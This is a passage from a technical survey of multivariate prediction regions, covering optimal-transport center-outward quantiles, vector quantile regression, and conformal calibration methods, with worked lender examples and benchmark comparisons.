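| C (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| D (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

A and B both fit best on the right, but moving B up lowers the score more than moving A up. Sending A right and B up scores 5 + 1 = 6, while sending A up and B right scores 4 + 3 = 7. In both cases, C goes left and D goes down, scoring 0 each. No other matching reaches 7. The total squared distance is 60 minus the score, so it is 53 for the best matching. C goes left even though its first coordinate isn't negative, because only the outputs' positions relative to each other matter.

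Because kernel weights are unequal, the program has to split the probability of some grid points between outputs. If the weights of A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each grid point still holds 0.25, the optimal plan sends all of the "up" point and 0.15 of the "right" point to A, and the other 0.10 of "right" to B. Del Barrio and colleagues assign each grid point to the output that receives most of its probability, with a rule for ties, so A gets both "up" and "right", B gets "down" and C gets "left". D receives less than another output at every grid point, so it is left out of the map, though a finer grid would include it.

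The matching defines the map only at the grid points. The last step extends it to a continuous map that keeps the monotonicity of optimal transport, and the estimated region $\hat{\mathbb{C}}(\tau \mid x)$ is the image of the ball of radius τ under this map. This region is connected, so it bridges any gap between clusters. The population region in the regression setting also bridges such gaps, because $\mathbf{Q}_\pm$ takes every value between the slopes on either side of a kink in the underlying convex function.

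### What converges, and under which conditions

The theorems of del Barrio and colleagues assume independent observations from one distribution and consistent weights, and they hold in the limit as both n and N grow. The stronger results also require the regularity condition from the previous section (density bounds and convex support) to hold for the distribution of Y at almost every input.

Under this condition the estimated map converges to the true one, uniformly on any closed part of the open ball that excludes the center. The contours converge in Pompeiu-Hausdorff distance, the smallest distance ν such that every point of either set lies within ν of the other set. For coverage, the most relevant result is the corollary

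$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \hat{\mathbb{C}}(\tau \mid X)\,\big|\,X\big) \;\longrightarrow\; \tau \quad\text{in probability}.$$

The corollary concerns conditional content, so it is stronger than a marginal limit, but it treats the input X as random. As n grows, the share of inputs at which the content misses τ by more than, say, two percentage points becomes negligible, though at any given n the content may still be far from τ at some inputs. Because content is bounded, the corollary also implies that the content of the estimated tube tends to τ.

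Convex support is easy to violate. If a harbor lies between two parts of a city, no taxi passenger can have a destination in the water. Without the regularity condition, the theorem guarantees only that the estimated region doesn't stick out of the true one:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat{\mathbb{C}}(\tau \mid X) \not\subset \mathbb{C}_\pm(\tau \mid X) + \varepsilon\text{-ball}\big) \to 0 \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 .$$

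A region that had shrunk to one central point would satisfy this. Del Barrio and colleagues derive a matching bound on content in a remark: any increasing sequence of sample sizes has a subsequence along which the limit superior of the conditional content is at most τ, for almost every x. A coverage guarantee needs a lower bound, but this is an upper bound, so a 90% region whose content settles at 60% would satisfy it. The proof cannot exclude such undercoverage, though the remark doesn't show that it occurs.

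There is no finite-sample coverage theorem in either case, and a short argument shows that a general one is impossible for this estimator. The interpolated map stays within the convex hull of the outputs it connects. Suppose Y is continuous and does not depend on X at all, so that the outputs of the k neighbors and the new output are exchangeable. The new output lies outside the hull of the others exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all k + 1. In d dimensions that hull has at least d + 1 corners, so

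$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \hat{\mathbb{C}}(\tau \mid x)\big) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{d+1}{k+1} \quad\text{for every } \tau < 1 .$$

With 18 neighbors, a region of any order has coverage of at most 89.5% for one output and 84.2% for two. With ten outputs and 100 neighbors, the maximum is 89.1%, but actual coverage is likely to be much lower because most points in a ten-dimensional cloud of that size are vertices of its convex hull. Conformal calibration on held-out data can correct the marginal coverage.

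### Simulated contours and ocean measurements

The simulations in the 2022 preprint start with a model that has one input, two outputs and a known answer:

$$Y = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ X^2 \end{pmatrix} + \Big(1+\tfrac32 \sin^2\big(\tfrac{\pi X}{2}\big)\Big)\,e .$$

The input x is uniform between −2 and 2, and e is standard bivariate normal. The standard deviation rises from 1 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = ±1 and falls back to 1 at x = ±2. The true contours are circles centered at (x, x²). At order 0.4, the radius is 1.01 at x = 0 and 2.53 at x = 1.

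Del Barrio and colleagues estimated these contours from 3,601, 10,000 and 128,020 observations, using 401, 1,000 and 6,401 neighbors respectively. The estimates followed both the parabola and the changing spread, and they approached the circles as n grew. An earlier method based on halfspace depth gave smoother contours in small samples and traced the parabola about as well, but it captured the spread less accurately. At n = 3,601, Gaussian kernel weights gave better contours than nearest neighbors. However, a Gaussian kernel gives every observation some weight, so the linear program has to include the whole dataset, and at n = 128,020 it was too large for a standard desktop computer.

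They also varied h from 0.05 to 0.3 and k from 101 to 625, and judged that neither choice made much difference in this model. That is hard to accept at the ends of the input range. At x = 2, all the neighbors lie on one side. With k = 401, their inputs run from about 1.55 to 2, and the average of X² over that range is 3.2 instead of 4. The neighbors' second output is therefore centered about 0.8 too low, compared with a true standard deviation of 1 at x = 2. The same calculation gives a shift of 0.2 for k = 101 and 1.2 for k = 625.

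In a second model the errors are banana-shaped, because the second error includes the square of the first. No formula for the true contours exists, so the preprint uses an estimate from 576,040 observations and 14,401 neighbors as a benchmark. The choice of h and k clearly affected how closely the estimates matched it. At x = 0, wider averaging made the contours smoother but misplaced them. The large-sample estimate recovered the banana's concave side, which convex depth contours cannot follow.

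In the 2024 journal version, del Barrio and colleagues repeat the exercise with 10,000 to 500,000 observations, choosing k by cross-validation at all but the largest size. For the circular model, the contours estimated from 500,000 observations are almost indistinguishable from the true ones. The article also tests four clusters of errors that rotate as the input changes, and the contours adapt to them.

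These comparisons are encouraging evidence about the contours' shape but weaker evidence about their coverage, because the article compares plotted contours and doesn't report how many new observations fall inside them. The highest order plotted is 0.8, but users of 90% or 95% regions need the outermost regions, which depend on the fewest observations.

The main real-data example uses measurements from the CalCOFI survey of the Pacific off California. The input is depth, down to 200 meters, and the outputs are temperature and salinity. Each region uses the nearest 6,401 of the 505,829 observations, about 1.3%. The regions shrink with depth. Near the surface, warmer water also tends to be saltier, but this relation gradually disappears further down. Plots of each output against depth show temperature falling almost linearly and salinity dipping before it rises again. The change in the relation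 between the two is hard to see in these plots, and separate intervals for each output would not show it either.

The survey has sampled since 1949, often at several depths on the same occasion, so the observations are unlikely to be independent, as the theorems require. This hardly matters for describing the data, but it would matter for a claim about coverage. In the paper's other dataset, of 1,986 women in the US Army, the regions for foot length and shin height (the height of the top of the tibia) were roughly circular and did not change size with stature. For data like these, a single region that moves with a linear forecast would be enough.

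### Vector quantile regression, the linear alternative

Local averaging discards most of the data at each input. A model with a fixed form can use all of it, and Carlier, Chernozhukov and Galichon proposed one in 2016, called vector quantile regression. As Kato and Wang (2026), in *Entropic Vector Quantile Regression*, describe it, the model makes the quantile map a linear function of the input, with an intercept:

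$$\mathbf{Q}(u \mid x) = b_0(u) + b_1(u)^\top x .$$

The point u is a multivariate rank, usually distributed uniformly on the unit cube, and each u has its own regression coefficients. With one output, the model becomes classical linear quantile regression.

The exact conditional map solves a transport problem with an independence constraint. Among all ways to attach a rank U to each observation (X, Y), minimize the average squared distance between U and Y, subject to U being independent of X. Independence means that customers of every type are spread over the ranks in the same way. Vector quantile regression imposes only the weaker requirement

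$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[X],$$

so that the average input is the same at every rank. If the true map is linear in x, then under technical conditions the weaker constraint gives the same solution.

If the map isn't linear, the weaker constraint can miss any effect of the input. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be X² plus a small amount of continuous noise. Ranking all the outcomes without regard to X puts the cases with X = 0 below rank 1/3 and the cases with X = ±1 above it. The average of X is 0 at every rank, so the constraint holds, and the method returns this ranking and the same interval for every input. The central 50% interval covers the ranks from 1/4 to 3/4, so it contains 25% of the outcomes at X = 0 and 62.5% at X = ±1. These average to exactly 50% over the inputs, so a check of marginal content would not detect the problem.

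The simulation in the journal version supports the same conclusion. With a linear trend, the median from vector quantile regression was practically identical to the truth. With the parabolic trend, it failed to detect the parabola at both n = 1,000 and n = 10,000, while the local estimator did well in both models. This is only one kind of misspecification, chosen by proponents of the local estimator, and it is not evidence against the linear model when the relation is close to linear. Del Barrio and colleagues, who are among those proponents, write that a linear method remains justified when the form of the relation is known.

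The comparison is limited to medians because the cube has no obvious family of central regions. Transporting a smaller centered cube with sides $\tau^{1/d}$, and therefore volume $\tau$, would produce a region that is not round even when the distribution looks the same in all directions. Replacing the cube with the ball is not straightforward, since the original algorithm differentiates a function over an evenly spaced grid and has numerical problems with the spherical uniform. Del Barrio and colleagues call a linear center-outward version "highly desirable".

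Recent work has concentrated on computing the linear model faster. The usual device is to add an entropy penalty with weight ε, which punishes couplings in which ranks and observations are strongly dependent. The duality results of Kato and Wang show that the optimal coupling then has a density of the form

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{f(u)+g(u)^\top x + h(x,y) - \tfrac12\|u-y\|^2}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

relative to independent ranks and observations. The functions f and h make the ranks and the data have their required distributions, and g enforces the constraint on the average input.

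For ordinary transport with this penalty, the Sinkhorn algorithm alternately updates f and h with explicit formulas. The constraint on the input adds an equation for g that has no explicit solution. Kato and Wang (2026), in *Sinkhorn Algorithms for Entropic Vector Quantile Regression*, take a single gradient step for g in each iteration instead of solving this equation. They prove that the gap to the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration if the data are bounded and the step is smaller than $2\varepsilon/M^2$, where M is the largest norm of a centered input. The number of operations per iteration is roughly the product of the numbers of reference points, observations and inputs.

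The penalty, however, changes the fitted coefficients. With centered inputs, $b_0(u)$ is a weighted mean of the outputs and $b_1(u)$ is a weighted least-squares slope, with weights that favor observations matched to rank u. When ε is very large, the weights become equal, every u gets the same ordinary least-squares fit, and a region built from these coefficients collapses to the conditional mean forecast. A small ε avoids this but slows the algorithm, because the guaranteed convergence rate worsens exponentially in 1/ε.

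In experiments with two outputs and up to 64 inputs, including body measurements of 4,082 male soldiers, convergence was indeed slower for smaller ε and for more inputs. At ε = 0.001 the gap barely shrank from one iteration to the next. The theoretical limit on step size was conservative, since steps 9 to 36 times as large still improved the objective in each of the first 100 iterations. All these results concern optimization. They make the linear model practical for more inputs than local averaging can handle, but they don't test its coverage, and the model can still have the wrong functional form.

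### Forecasting time series

Observations in a time series depend on each other, so the consistency theorems above do not apply. *Nonparametric Vector Quantile Autoregression* (González-Sanz, Hallin and Yao, 2025) extends the center-outward estimator to this case. The input is the current vector of the series and the output is the next one. Kernel weights are larger for past moments when the series was near its present value, and the transport step uses the vectors that followed those moments. Where the transport step splits a grid point's probability among several outputs, this version maps the point to their weighted average. In the four-customer example with unequal weights, the "right" point would map to 0.6A + 0.4B = (4.2, 2.8) instead of to A.

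Instead of independence, the theory assumes that the series is stationary (its joint distributions do not change over time), that its future depends on the past only through the present value or a fixed number of recent values, and that the influence of the past fades exponentially. Under these assumptions, and density and support conditions like those above, the conditional content again tends to τ.

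The paper also derives convergence rates, which show how much data the method needs. With more than four outputs, a compactly supported series and a suitable bandwidth, the bound on the mean squared error of the map falls like $T^{-1/d}$, apart from the error of the grid, where T is the length of the series and d is the number of outputs. The rate for a single distribution without inputs is $T^{-2/d}$. For six outputs, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data with an input and 8 times as much without one. González-Sanz and colleagues don't expect their bound to be sharp, so the method may need less data than the bound implies.

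Their simulations use two outputs and series of 40,000 to 800,000 observations. In two stationary examples, the contours tracked large changes in location and spread, and accuracy improved with longer series. The best bandwidth in these examples was between 0.4 and 0.6 times the average distance between observations. In a third example, with clover-shaped noise, the best bandwidth was only 0.1 times that distance, and wider averaging blurred the clover shape.

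That third example also breaks the assumptions, because the clover slowly rotates over time. The estimates were still surprisingly good, probably in part because the input in this example carries much of the information about the rotation. When the current value lies in one of the clover's arms, its position reveals the orientation. The estimates would be worse for a series whose current value did not reflect changes in its behavior.

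The example also shows what regions add to a point forecast, because the median of the next value was nearly the same whatever the current value, while the contours around it varied widely. González-Sanz and colleagues then applied the method to brain recordings from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy people. For pairs of electrodes, the patients' contours were rounder, which they interpret as weaker coordination between brain regions, in line with earlier medical findings. As with the ocean data, the regions here describe a joint distribution, and an error of a few percentage points in their content would do little harm.

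## Finite-sample coverage by conformal calibration

Coverage errors of a few percentage points matter to a lender that promises 90% joint coverage, but the convergence theorems do not bound the coverage error at any given sample size. Conformal calibration avoids this problem by using the estimated transport map only to rank outcomes, and by setting the size of the region with a rule that treats the future case like the calibration cases.

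### Why an exact match to the calibration data is not enough

For each of n calibration cases, the nonconformity score is the vector of forecast errors $Z_i = Y_i - \hat f(X_i)$, which has d components instead of one. An optimal matching pairs each score with one of n reference points in the unit ball. If 90% of the reference points lie within radius 0.9, then exactly 90% of the calibration scores have rank at most 0.9. This holds for any data, because the percentage depends only on the reference points.

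The future score $Z_{n+1}$ is not matched to a reference point, so the user has to extend the map beyond the matched scores to rank it. The resulting rank need not be uniform between 0 and 1. One consequence is the coverage ceiling for the estimator of del Barrio and colleagues.

For a single output, the lender could widen the region to allow for the estimation error. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the gap between sample shares and true probabilities for every distribution. With 1,000 observations, the gap is at most 4.3 percentage points at all values simultaneously in at least 95% of samples. Ndiaye explains that this approach is unattractive for transport maps because the available results bound the map's average squared error, not its largest error. Without extra smoothness, no estimator has a better worst-case rate than the slow one given earlier for a single distribution,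 so halving the typical error can take about a thousand times as much data with ten outputs.

### Fitting the map on one split and the radius on another

The simpler repair gives up the idea that radius 0.9 must contain 90% of the outcomes. Thurin, Nadjahi and Boyer (2025), in *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction*, divide the calibration data into two parts, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases. Their procedure, OT-CP, then has three steps:

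1. Match the $n_1$ error vectors of the first part to reference vectors $U_i = (i/n_1)\,\theta_i$, where the $\theta_i$ are random directions. The lengths of the reference vectors run from $1/n_1$ to 1.
2. Extend the matching to all error vectors. A vector s goes to the $U_i$ with the largest value of $\langle U_i, s\rangle - \psi_i$, where the constants $\psi_i$ come from the matching problem and make the rule reproduce the matching on the first part. The length of that $U_i$ is the rank r(s).
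3. Compute the ranks of the $n_2$ error vectors in the second part, and let ρ be the $\lceil (n_2+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest. For a new input x, return every y with $r(y-\hat f(x)) \le \rho$.

The prediction model needs its own training data, so the full procedure uses three separate datasets. The region shifts with the forecast but has the same shape at every input. An adaptive version lets the map depend on the input.

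The coverage proof is short. Write $k = \lceil (n_2+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and hold the first part of the data fixed, so that r is a fixed function. The $n_2$ ranks from the second part and the rank of the future case are then exchangeable numbers. The future rank is at most the k-th smallest of the other $n_2$ exactly when it is at most the k-th smallest of all $n_2+1$. At least k of the $n_2+1$ numbers meet this condition, and by exchangeability each is equally likely to do so. Therefore

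$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \hat C(X)\big) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n_2+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

For the upper bound, suppose that no rank occurs more than t times among the $n_2+1$. Then at most k − 1 + t of them are at or below the k-th smallest, and

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \hat C(X)\big) \;\le\; \frac{k-1+t}{n_2+1} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{t}{n_2+1}.$$

Ties matter because the rank map has only $n_1$ possible values. With $n_1 = 100$ and $n_2 = 999$, some rank must occur at least ten times among the thousand calibration and test points, so at a 90% target the bound cannot rule out coverage of 91%. In the extreme case, the map gives every error vector the same rank and the region is the whole output space. Breaking ties at random reduces $t$ to 1.

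Klein, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Conformal Prediction using Optimal Transport*, replace the matching with an entropic map, which sends a score to a weighted average of m reference points:

$$T_\varepsilon(s) = \sum_{j=1}^m p_j(s)\,u_j, \qquad p_j(s) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|s-u_j\|^2 - g_j}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The Sinkhorn algorithm computes the constants $g_j$, and m need not equal the number of scores. The weights vary smoothly with s, so ties practically disappear. But averaging pulls the ranks toward the center, so they are no longer uniform, even for the scores used in the fit. With a very large ε, every score lands near the center, and a region of radius 0.9 would contain all of them. Klein and colleagues therefore calibrate the length $\|T_\varepsilon(s)\|$ as they would any scalar score.

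They also argue that the theory of Thurin and colleagues does not cover entropic maps, because it relies on the ranks being a permutation of $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$. The proof above requires only that the map not depend on the second part of the data, so it covers entropic maps too. The coverage lemma of Klein and colleagues requires the region to treat all n + 1 scores symmetrically. Fitting the map on the scores that set the radius, but not on the future score, breaks this symmetry, so in practice an entropic map also needs a separate split.

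The coverage guarantee does not depend on optimal transport and would hold even for a map with random coefficients. Transport affects only the shape of the region. If both the scores and the reference distribution are normal, the transport map is linear, and Klein and colleagues note that the calibrated score is then the Mahalanobis distance (the distance after standardizing with the covariance matrix). In that case, the method produces the same ellipsoids as older conformal procedures.

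### Coverage after a single calibration

Suppose the lender has 99 cases in the second part and a 90% target. Then k = 90, the threshold ρ is the 90th smallest rank, and without ties the average coverage is exactly 90%.

After one particular calibration, the coverage is a fixed number G(ρ), where G is the distribution function of a new case's rank. If the scores are independent and their ranks continuous, then G turns the 99 ranks into independent uniform numbers, and G(ρ) is the 90th smallest of these. It is at most t exactly when at least 90 of the 99 numbers are at most t:

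$$\mathbb{P}\big(G(\rho)\le t\big) = \sum_{j=90}^{99}\binom{99}{j}\,t^{\,j}(1-t)^{99-j}.$$

This is the distribution function of a Beta(90, 10) variable. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.9\cdot 0.1/101}$, or about 3 percentage points. The lender's actual coverage has a 46% chance of being below 90% and a 6% chance of being below 85%.

A lender that wants more assurance can use the 95th smallest rank instead of the 90th. The region becomes larger, the average coverage rises to 95%, and the probability that the actual coverage is below 90% drops to 2.5%. These figures don't depend on the number of outputs or the quality of the map.

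Independence matters for coverage given the calibration sample, even though the average guarantee needs only exchangeability. If a lender has only 100 customers and draws 99 of them at random for calibration, the remaining customer is either inside the region or outside it. Coverage given the calibration sample is therefore either 100% or 0%, and the 90% holds only on average over the possible draws.

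The threshold is finite only if $n_2 \ge 1/\alpha - 1$, which requires at least 9 cases for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the largest observed rank, and $\mathbb{P}(G(\rho)\le t) = t^{\,n_2}$. With nine cases, the probability that coverage is below 80% is $0.8^9$, or 13%. With 19 or 99 cases, the probability that the true miss rate is more than twice the permitted one is about 14%.

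### Matching each candidate together with the data

The drawback of splitting is that each case helps determine either the region's shape or its size, but not both. Ndiaye uses all n calibration scores for both purposes by including each candidate score z in the transport problem. The optimal matching assigns n + 1 reference points, fixed in advance, to $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ and z. The point matched to z is its label.

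Let z be the true future score. The total squared distance does not depend on the order of the n + 1 scores, so if the optimal matching is unique, reordering the scores does not change any score's label. Since the scores are exchangeable and each label belongs to exactly one of them, the future score has probability 1/(n + 1) of receiving any particular label. If the user accepts a fixed set J of labels, the region of all candidates with labels in J has coverage exactly |J|/(n + 1). The natural choice is to add labels to J from the center outward until it contains at least (n + 1)(1 − α) of them.

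There are infinitely many candidates, and each has its own matching problem. Trying only a grid of candidates would need $q^d$ matchings for q values per output, and the accepted grid points alone would not carry the guarantee. Ndiaye observes that once the candidate takes the reference point $m_j$, the calibration scores have to share the others at some minimum cost $\ell_j$, which does not depend on z. The candidate's label is therefore the j that minimizes

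$$\|z-m_j\|^2 + \ell_j .$$

Comparing two labels cancels the term $\|z\|^2$ and leaves a linear inequality. The candidates with label j therefore form a convex polyhedron. There are at most n + 1 of these polyhedra, and together they cover the whole space.

For example, let the four vectors matched by hand earlier, A = (5, 4), B = (3, 1), C = (0, 2) and D = (2, 0), be calibration scores, and add the center of the ball to the four reference points "right", "up", "left" and "down" at radius 0.5. As before, a matching's score is twice the sum of its inner products, and the best matching has the largest score.

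| Label of the candidate $(z_1, z_2)$ | Best score of A–D on the other four labels | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 7 | 7 |
| Right | 4 | 4 + $z_1$ |
| Up | 5 | 5 + $z_2$ |
| Left | 7 | 7 − $z_1$ |
| Down | 7 | 7 − $z_2$ |

A candidate is assigned to the center if 7 is the largest total, which happens when $z_1$ is between 0 and 3 and $z_2$ is between 0 and 2. This rectangle is the region with 20% coverage because it corresponds to one of the five labels. The candidate (4, 1) has the totals 7, 8, 6, 3 and 6, so it is assigned to the right, and B, which would otherwise be there, moves to the center. A map fitted in advance never reassigns other points in this way.

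One matching is enough for every $\ell_j$, because the others follow from it by chains of moves. Solving a separate matching problem for each would take on the order of $n^4$ operations. With the center free, the score is 7. To free "up" instead, A has to leave. Moving A straight to the center loses 4 points. It is better to move A to "right", which gains 1, and B from "right" to the center, which loses 3. This gives the 5 in the table. Finding the best chain for every label is a shortest-path problem, which a single search solves in on the order of $n^2$ operations. The whole computation therefore takes $O(n^3)$ operations, the same order as one matching. In Ndiaye's timing tests with at least 100 scores, it took at most twice as long as a single matching.

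### When the region is bounded

In the example, only the center's cell is bounded, and the other four extend to infinity. For any set of reference points, a candidate far away in a given direction is best matched to the reference point farthest in that direction, which is always on the boundary of the set's convex hull. Any reference point strictly inside the hull therefore has a bounded cell.

Ndiaye illustrates this with 99 scores and 100 reference points, ten on each of ten shells. The nine inner shells give a bounded region with exactly 90% coverage. Any target above 90% requires the outermost shell, which makes the region the entire plane. Twenty shells of five points each would allow a bounded region with 95% coverage.

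For any reference set in d dimensions, the hull has at least d + 1 corners, and each corner's cell is unbounded, so a bounded region has coverage of at most 1 − (d + 1)/(n + 1). To reach a 90% target with a bounded region, the lender needs at least 29 scores for two outputs and 39 for three, rather than 9.

The split method has the same problem, because its rank map also compares linear functions of the score. Its reference vectors have random directions and very different lengths, so a vector at a corner of their hull can be much shorter than ρ, especially when $n_1$ is small or there are many outputs. The region then extends to infinity even though the threshold is finite.

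Shells also make coverage change in steps. With ten shells of ten points, a target of 85% produces 90% coverage. Ndiaye removes the excess by randomization. The method divides the ball into n + 1 cells of equal probability, one for each label, draws a random point in the candidate's cell, and accepts the candidate if that point lies within radius 1 − α. For the true outcome, the random point follows the spherical uniform distribution exactly, so coverage equals the target at every level. In simulations with normal and skewed errors and 99 or 999 scores, average coverage over 500 repetitions followed the predicted steps without randomization and stayed near the target with it. The drawback is that chance determines whether a borderline outcome belongs to the region.

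These are all averages over calibration samples. The derivation of the Beta law requires a map fixed before calibration, so it does not apply to this version.

### Predictive distributions

A region contains the plausible outcomes but doesn't show the lender how probable each part of it is. The cells can also provide these probabilities. Ndiaye gives each cell probability 1/(n + 1) and lets the user choose how to spread it within the cell. To simulate an outcome, one picks a cell at random, draws an error vector from it and adds the vector to the forecast. For a single output, the cells are the gaps between the sorted observations, and the construction goes back to Dempster in 1963 and Hill in 1968. Vovk and colleagues developed it into conformal predictive distributions in 2017. The version for vectors is, to Ndiaye's knowledge, the first with finite-sample calibration.

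Besides calibration, the definition requires the map from outcomes to reference points to be monotone, as a distribution function is on the real line. Plain forecast errors satisfy this requirement, but errors multiplied by a general matrix may not. Standardizing the outputs first may therefore break monotonicity, although the coverage guarantee still holds.

The guarantee applies only to sets made up of whole cells. In the example with four vectors, the rectangle has a probability of 20% however the user fills the cells. But the probability that the first error exceeds 5 can be anywhere from 0 to 60%, depending on the filling, because this event cuts through the "right", "up" and "down" cells. More data make the cells smaller, but the outermost ones remain infinite, so tail probabilities and expected losses depend on assumptions about them. With plain forecast errors, the distribution also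 has the same shape at every input, so it cannot show that some customers are less predictable than others.

### The dispute over calibrated directional regions

Calibration does not require transport, and one method that doesn't use it has drawn an objection from the quantile literature. In *Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning*, Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021) start from directional quantiles, whose regions contain less probability than each of the half-spaces that define them. They calculate that a region with 90% content requires directional quantiles at level 99.38% for three independent normal outputs. The same calculation for ten outputs gives 99.997%, a level too extreme to estimate from an ordinary sample.

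Feldman and colleagues allow non-convex regions by training a neural network, a conditional variational autoencoder, to map the outcomes at each input to a roughly normal distribution and back. They build a convex region in the transformed space and map it back to the original output space, where it can have any shape.

A separate calibration step then corrects the coverage. It measures the distance from each held-out outcome to the nearest point of its predicted region, takes the $\lceil (n_2+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest distance, γ, and expands every region by γ in all directions. If the initial regions cover too much, they shrink instead, by a similar rule based on the distance to the nearest point outside the region. This guarantees marginal coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution and sample size, provided the data are exchangeable. The argument is the same as for OT-CP,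 with a distance in place of the rank.

In their 2022 preprint, del Barrio and colleagues call the network transformation "clever" but object that the probability contents of the regions "remain out of control", because they still depend on the distribution of the data. The passage does not mention the calibration step. Feldman and colleagues, for their part, complain that directional and vector quantile regression are not guaranteed to reach the desired coverage. The two complaints concern different guarantees:

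| Region | Content at a given input | Marginal coverage with finite data |
|---|---|---|
| Center-outward, true distribution known | exactly τ | not applicable |
| Center-outward, estimated | tends to τ under regularity conditions | no guarantee |
| Feldman and colleagues, before calibration | depends on the distribution | no guarantee |
| Feldman and colleagues, after calibration | depends on the distribution | at least 1 − α |

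The lender's two equal groups of customers show how both sides can be right. Spending errors have a standard deviation of 100 for the salaried and 300 for the self-employed. Suppose the initial intervals are exact 68% intervals, ±100 and ±300. To reach 90% overall, calibration adds about 114 to each side, giving ±214 and ±414. Average coverage is then 90%, as the theorem guarantees, but coverage is 97% for the salaried and 83% for the self-employed. With other spreads, the group percentages would differ, which is the dependence del Barrio and colleagues mean.

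Part of the problem is that the correction is measured as a distance. If the lender instead raised the order of both intervals from 0.68 to 0.90, the intervals would become ±164 and ±493, and each group would have 90% coverage. This works only because the initial intervals were correct for both groups, which is not guaranteed when they are estimated from data.

The objection fails against marginal coverage after calibration but is correct about content at a given input. It applies equally to estimated center-outward regions, whose content at any finite sample size also depends on the distribution. The approaches are also compatible, since Feldman and colleagues designed their calibration step for any multiple-output quantile method, and the adaptive version of OT-CP calibrates the ranks of the conditional center-outward estimator.

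## How region shape, output dimension and computing cost compare across methods

Calibration gives every score the same marginal coverage guarantee, so the choice between scores depends on the size and shape of the regions, how coverage varies over the inputs, and computing time.

### Six families of scores

Most published methods build on one of six scores.

| Family | Score of outcome y at input x | Region |
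|---|---|---|
| Box | $\max_j \lvert y_j-\hat f_j(x)\rvert / b_j$ | box with sides proportional to $b_1,\dots,b_d$ |
| Ellipsoid (Mahalanobis) | $\lVert \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(y-\hat f(x))\rVert$ | ellipsoid around the forecast |
| Density level set | $-\hat p(y \mid x)$ | outcomes above a density threshold |
| Balls around samples | $\min_l \lVert y-\tilde Y_l\rVert$ | union of balls |
| Latent ball | $\lVert \hat Q^{-1}(y;x)\rVert$ | image of a ball under an invertible network |
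| Transport rank | $\lVert \hat T(y-\hat f(x))\rVert$ | preimage of a ball under a transport map |

The box needs only a point forecast $\hat f$ and a width $b_j$ for each output. The ellipsoid uses a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ of the forecast errors instead of the widths. The density score needs a model with an explicit density $\hat p$. The balls need only simulated outcomes $\tilde Y_1, \dots, \tilde Y_L$, so they work with any generative model.

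*CONTRA* (Fang, Tan and Huang, 2025) uses the latent-ball score with a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns normally distributed noise $z$ into outcomes $\hat Q(z;x)$. The method runs the calibration outcomes through the network in reverse, measures each one's distance from the origin, and takes the usual quantile of these distances as the radius of a ball. The network then maps the ball to a region in the output space. Because the network is continuous, the region is connected, which makes it easier to interpret than a scatter of balls. A variant for other forecasting models trains a simple flow on the forecast errors, but requires a third data split.

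Two flows that fit the data equally well can map the same latent ball to regions of different shape, because a flow, unlike the map that defines a transport rank, need not be the gradient of a convex function.

### Nine methods on thirteen datasets

Dheur and colleagues compared nine methods from four of these families, leaving out ellipsoids and transport ranks of forecast errors. Their 13 datasets have between 7,207 and 50,000 observations and 2 to 16 outputs. They reserved 2,048 observations per dataset for calibration and repeated each experiment ten times. They gave every method the same underlying flow model so that differences in the results would come from the scores. Besides region size and computing time, they measured marginal coverage and three proxies for conditional coverage. They found similar results when they repeated the study with a random forest and a Gaussian mixture.

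Two of the methods adapt a simpler score to the input. The adaptive density method replaces $-\hat p(y \mid x)$ with the model's probability of drawing an outcome whose predicted density is at least as high as that of y. An outcome at the edge of the model's 90% highest-density region then scores 0.9 at every input, whether the forecast is precise or vague. The adaptive ball method makes the same conversion, and the radius of its balls varies with the input.

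The table gives region sizes for six of the methods. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Taxi, 2 outputs, median | Ocean (CalCOFI), 2 outputs, median | scm1d, 16 outputs, median | scm1d, 16 outputs, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 4.26 | 2.13 | 0.53 | 240,000 |
| Density, one threshold | 2.62 | 1.67 | 0.87 | 78 |
| Density, adaptive | 2.62 | 1.99 | 0.24 | 270 million |
| Balls, one radius | 4.03 | 2.33 | 0.70 | 57 |
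| Balls, adaptive | 4.02 | 2.81 | 0.22 | 150 million |
| Latent balls | 4.94 | 2.70 | 0.20 | 150 million |

The adaptive density method had the smallest median region size on nine of the 13 datasets and tied for smallest on a tenth. The single density threshold had the smallest mean size on 12. The rankings differ because a few inputs with very uncertain outcomes dominate the mean.

The lender example shows how this happens. Half of the customers are salaried, with a standard deviation of 100 in their spending errors, and half are self-employed, with a standard deviation of 300. An adaptive threshold gives intervals of ±164 and ±493, with an average half-width of 329. A single density threshold gives ±204 and ±422, which lowers the average to 313, but it covers 96% of the salaried customers and 84% of the self-employed. If slightly more than half of the customers are salaried, the median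 interval is the salaried one, so the adaptive threshold gives the smaller median. A small mean size can therefore result from poor coverage at difficult inputs, and Dheur and colleagues found weak conditional coverage for the single threshold.

The latent-ball results are especially relevant to center-outward regions because the flow in this study is the gradient of a convex function at every input, which makes its latent balls conditional transport regions with a Gaussian reference distribution. By median size, the latent balls were smaller than boxes on only six of the 13 datasets. They were 27% larger than boxes on the ocean measurements that del Barrio and colleagues had used to illustrate their estimator. A flexible shape therefore does not ensure a small region, although the extra volume was not wasted, since the latent balls' conditional coverage was among the best.

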